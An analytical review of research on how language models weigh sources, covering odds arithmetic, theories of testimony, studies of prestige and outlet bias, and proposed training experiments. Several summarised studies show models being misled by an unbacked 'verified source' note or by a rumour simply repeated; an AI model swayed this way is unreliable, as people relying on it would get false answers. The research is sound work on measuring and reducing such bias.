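Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a journal gives one while six blogs give the other. If the journal is right 90% of the time and each blog 60%, the journal gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer and a single blog gives 1.5 to 1 for the other. The odds from independent sources multiply, so if one blogger's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the six blogs give 1.5<sup>6</sup>, or 11.4 to 1, and narrowly outweigh the journal. If five of the blogs copied the sixth, all six give only 1.5 to 1.

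| Blogs that contradict the journal | Odds for the blogs' answer | Probability that the journal is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 to 1 | 86% |
| Six copies of one | 1.5 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent blogs and four copies | 2.25 to 1 | 80% |
| Six independent blogs | 11.4 to 1 | 44% |

No fixed document weight can reproduce these probabilities, because weights add while independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds. If a model's probabilities followed the weighted frequency of each answer, the journal would need 6 times the weight of a blog to produce the correct probability against one blog, 8 times against two and 1.6 times against ten. Against six copies of the same blog, it would need 36 times the weight, unless the developer removed the duplicates first.

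The same arithmetic gives a measure of credentialism. Let o(text) be the odds a model gives a claim when it reads the text without a source, and o(text, name) the odds when the source's name is added. The excess credit is

$$E=\frac{o(\text{text, name})}{o(\text{text})}\Big/\,L,\qquad L=\frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{true, text})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{false, text})}$$

L is the factor by which the name should raise the odds, given the source's record on similar claims. E is 1 if the model gives the name the right amount of credit, above 1 if it gives too much, and below 1 if it gives too little. If a journal's name should multiply the odds by 9 but moves the model from even odds to 30 to 1, then E is 30/9, or about 3.3. L also depends on the text itself. If an article contains a proof that the model can check line by line, the publisher's name should barely change the odds.

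### Arguments for and against deference

Philosophers have long disagreed about when to believe what others say. David Hume argued in 1748 that people are justified in relying on reports only because experience has shown that reports are usually true. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are naturally disposed to believe one another, and that children could learn very little otherwise. On Hume's view, trust in a journal has to be based on its record, while Reid's view supports giving even an unknown blogger some trust until there is a reason for doubt.

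John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) makes a strong case for deferring to experts. A layperson often can't assess the evidence for a medical claim, so a judgement based on their own reading may be less rational than accepting a specialist's. But Alvin Goldman points out in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that extra experts add little if they just repeat one leader's view, so six professors can present the same problem as the six copied blogs.

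The case against deference concerns people whose word gets too little credit. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice when it results from a hearer's prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe. José Medina later argued that giving some speakers too much credit can cause the same harm, because hearers judge speakers against each other.

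*Whose Facts Win?* says in its ethics statement that trust in institutions is generally good, but warns that lobbyists can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. Access to review is also unequal, so a missing review record should leave the odds that a claim is true nearly unchanged, unless there is evidence that similar unreviewed claims are usually wrong.

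### How to run the test

1. Choose claims with documented answers, half of them true and half false, on subjects where the model is often unsure.
2. Present each claim in identical words with no source, with an invented source, and with real sources of high and low standing.
3. When the model has to choose between two texts, show them in both orders, because many models favour whichever comes first or last.
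4. Record the probability the model gives each answer, since a preference can be present without changing the final choice.
5. Compare the effect of each name with that source's measured record on similar claims.
6. Repeat the test with several independent weak sources, and again with copies of a single weak source.

The test needs both true and false claims. Suppose a famous journal's name raises a model's acceptance of true claims from 60% to 80% and of false claims from 40% to 60%. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model is right 60% of the time with or without the name. Accuracy would fall by 20 points on a test with only false claims and rise by 20 points on a test with only true ones.

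The fifth step matters because a balanced test is designed to remove the connection between the journal's name and the truth. If 90% of the journal's real claims are true, the same model would judge 76% of them correctly with the name and 60% without it. A model can therefore seem to rely too much on the name in the test and still be more accurate with it in real use.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind with trivia questions. They added a note that "the verified source" gave a certain answer, using the same wording for right and wrong answers. When the note gave a wrong answer, seven of eight models (all but Gemini 3.1 Pro) abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had got right without it. In the five open models, a note worded as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and one citing the verified source changed the most, so the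 models responded to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to its content.

A model that is 80% sure of its answer should switch if a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees. But the notes gave no track record for the source, and anyone can type the word "verified". The results show that such a note is a dangerous input, although they don't show how much a model should defer to a source with a known record.

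### What models do with real outlets

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of source preference in trained models. The researchers gave twelve models pairs of texts with the same meaning, attached a different news outlet, journal or online shop to each, and asked which text or product was better, varying the order. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

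Some of these preferences look like warranted trust. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision. A model that followed fame alone would have favoured the journal for both. Other preferences are harder to defend. Models treated a newspaper's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its founding year or the number of years since then. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its X handle.

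When two texts are equivalent, the source is a reasonable tie-breaker, so these comparisons can't show that a name outweighs better evidence. Khan and colleagues also tested real news coverage of 3,855 events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The models' choices changed when the researchers included the outlets' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices tended to follow the names, so right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. The names had an effect separate from the text, but the study didn't measure which article was more accurate.

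In *Brand-as-Memory* (July 2026), Liao and Cao varied the quality of the evidence in news articles and gave screenshots of them to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. Half the articles cited named sources and public records. The others reported the same facts with anonymous sources and sensational wording. In the main model, the outlet's brand influenced the credibility judgement about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did.

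| | Well-known outlet, poor sourcing | Tabloid, good sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "yes" against "no" | +1.58 | −1.00 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83% | 27% |

In five of the seven models the researchers tested, the outlet's name outweighed the article's sourcing. The name of the article's author had little effect in most of the models. But the researchers asked whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", which is partly a question about the outlet, so the outlet's name should influence the answer. Asking whether a particular claim in the article was true would better test whether a model defers to prestige.

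The main model's ranking of outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. This suggests that the model's trust is largely warranted, but the correlation is based on only eight outlets, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also made errors among those eight, such as rating the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror* when the professional raters did the opposite.

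### Invented sources and repeated claims

*Whose Facts Win?* uses invented sources and facts because a model may have learned the reputations of real outlets from many places. The researchers gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, then measured how the sources' names changed the probability of each answer. They used 7,440 pairs of tables, each in both orders.

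The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, although popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. An academic title had only a weak effect. On this evidence, models respond more to the kind of institution than to a person's credentials.

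The researchers then set social media users against a government agency, with the users' answer supported in three different ways.

| Support for the social media answer | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points |
| The same user's table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |

Showing the same user's table twice reversed the preference for the government agency in every model, but naming a second user on a single table did not. The copy had about five times the effect of the second user. By the odds in the blog example, a second independent user should have had the larger effect, because a copy adds no new evidence. There is also no good reason for two users' shared answer to count so much more when it appears in two tables instead of one.

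A model can therefore prefer institutional sources and still be easily misled by low-status ones. A developer who measured only that preference might conclude that the model would resist a rumour, even though someone could overcome the preference by posting the rumour twice.

### When the model can read the whole argument

Simulated peer review is a good test of whether a model defers to prestige, because the model gets the whole paper and the author's university should add little. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers, changing only the details about the author. All nine models favoured higher-ranked universities, but most of the final ratings were ties. With Ministral 8B on accepted papers, the higher-ranked university got the higher rating in 4.3% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 1.5%.

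The gap was much clearer when the researchers calculated an average rating from the probabilities the model gave each score. The stronger university then won 68.6% of comparisons and the weaker one 26.6%. These figures count every win, however small the margin, so they show a consistent preference, but one that may rarely change a decision. The preference could still matter for papers near the cut-off. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from a stronger university, compared with 17.5% when they came from a weaker one.

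In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o mini. They attributed ten published papers to Harvard, Stanford or one of two less famous public universities nearby. Papers attributed to the less famous universities got lower quality scores in every field, while the effects on rejection were smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for the number of tests. Human reviewers can also favour prestige. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions.

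A university's name may be informative even here, since a reviewer can't tell from a paper whether its authors recorded their data honestly. But the studies provide no evidence that dishonest recording is rarer in papers from the favoured universities, so the preference is better classed as credentialism than as warranted trust.

Other studies find little effect of prestige. In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), models read conflicting web pages on questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or made a page slightly less persuasive. Adding a sentence stating that the page was about the question made it considerably more persuasive. The researchers didn't show the models the pages' addresses or dates, so the result is evidence about scholarly style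 and offers little evidence about famous names.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) attached real or invented citations to true and false claims and sorted the journals and other venues into four tiers of prestige. Across seven models, error rates for invented citations differed by only 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points between tiers, and they didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige.

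This is the best evidence against a general deference to prestige, but it is limited because half the citations came from a different field from the claim, which is a sensible reason to ignore the journal's standing. The study's other main result is also hard to reconcile with deference. Invented citations made models more likely to get true claims wrong, by 3 to 22 points, although a model that deferred to a citation should have accepted the claim it supported. The citations may have made the models suspicious or simply distracted them.

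The status of a person giving advice seems to matter more than the rank of a journal. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 models on mathematical, legal and medical questions. Misleading endorsements did more damage when the endorser was described as more expert, and they also made the models more confident in wrong answers. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that attributing a clearly false claim to the World Health Organization moved all four models tested towards accepting it, but that more authoritative sources made the models more resistant to absolutist claims.

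Some models may give expertise too little weight. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) gave two medical models identical statements about X-rays and other scans, labelled as coming from either a senior radiologist or a medical student. One model changed its answer in 46.1% of cases with the radiologist label and 42.5% with the student label. The other showed no significant difference between the labels. A senior radiologist is presumably right more often than a student, so a gap of 3.6 points could well be too small.

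### Whether instructions can remove the preference

In Khan and colleagues' news test, telling the models not to favour any source did little, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. In Liao and Cao's test, a one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the brand's effect by 89%. An important difference is that Liao and Cao told the model what to use instead, and their articles differed clearly in sourcing. The models and tasks also differed, so a developer should test any such instruction on the intended use.

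*Whose Facts Win?* found that an instruction to consider the sources' credibility and disregard repetition helped only partly. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and adding a prompt about credibility, worked better. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 73% of the original preference between sources. Keeping that preference is useful if it was warranted, but the method would preserve an unwarranted one just as well.

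### The missing link to document weights

These studies show that trained models have source preferences, but not that giving documents more weight produced them. Khan and colleagues state that they did not investigate the causes, which could lie in pretraining or in the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The researchers' own results suggest that later training matters. Two of their models started from the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, but were trained differently afterwards, and their preferences differed markedly. The researchers also searched ten pretraining collections for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. The pretraining text could still be the cause, because counting one phrase doesn't distinguish praise from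 criticism.

Liao and Cao attribute a difference between two models of about the same size to their pretraining data, but the models came from different developers and also differed in other ways. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed, in experiments with random tags, that training can make a model learn more from a source with a good record, but they didn't vary how much weight each source had.

Giving a journal's articles more weight also may not teach the model to defer to the journal, because the weight carries no information about where a document came from. If the developer triples the weight of the articles after removing the journal's name from their text, the model has little basis for connecting the extra training with that name. If the name remains in the heading, or other articles in the favoured set keep citing the journal, the model sees the name more often and alongside more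 of the favoured text.

### An experiment that could supply the link

The cleanest version would use invented journals, so that no earlier text could affect their reputations. The developer would create four groups of journals that match in subject, style and number of articles. In two groups, 90% of the claims would be right, and in the other two, 60%. Within each pair, one group would get normal weight and the other triple weight. Separate documents, all at normal weight, would show which claims were right. The developer would train several models from the same checkpoint and move the journals' names between groups from one run to the next, in case some names sound more impressive.

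After training, each model would estimate how likely new claims are to be true, both with each journal's name attached and with no journal named. The table shows one possible result, using invented figures. Each figure gives the odds a model assigns to a claim attributed to a journal, when it would give the same claim even odds with no journal named.

| Journal's record | Normal weight | Triple weight |
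|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 6 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The rise from 6 to 9 in the top row would not be credentialism, because the extra training could have helped the model learn the journals' true record, which warrants odds of 9 to 1. The rise from 1.5 to 3 in the bottom row would be credentialism. The model would be giving unreliable journals twice the credit they had earned, and their weight would be the only reason. If the bottom row stayed at 1.5, the model would have learned nothing false about those journals from the weights.

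A second experiment would use real documents. Starting from one checkpoint of an open model, the developer would train four versions, with reviewed articles at normal or triple weight and the journals' names either kept or removed throughout, including from headings, citations and web addresses. If triple weight strengthened the model's preference for famous journals only when the names were present, the developer could keep the extra weight and remove the names from some or all of the articles. If the preference grew both with and without the names, the cause would have to be something else in the text, such as academic style.

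The developer should test all four versions before and after identical assistant training, since that training could create, hide or remove a preference. The tests should measure probabilities as well as final answers, because the peer-review models mostly gave tied ratings while their probabilities favoured the stronger universities.
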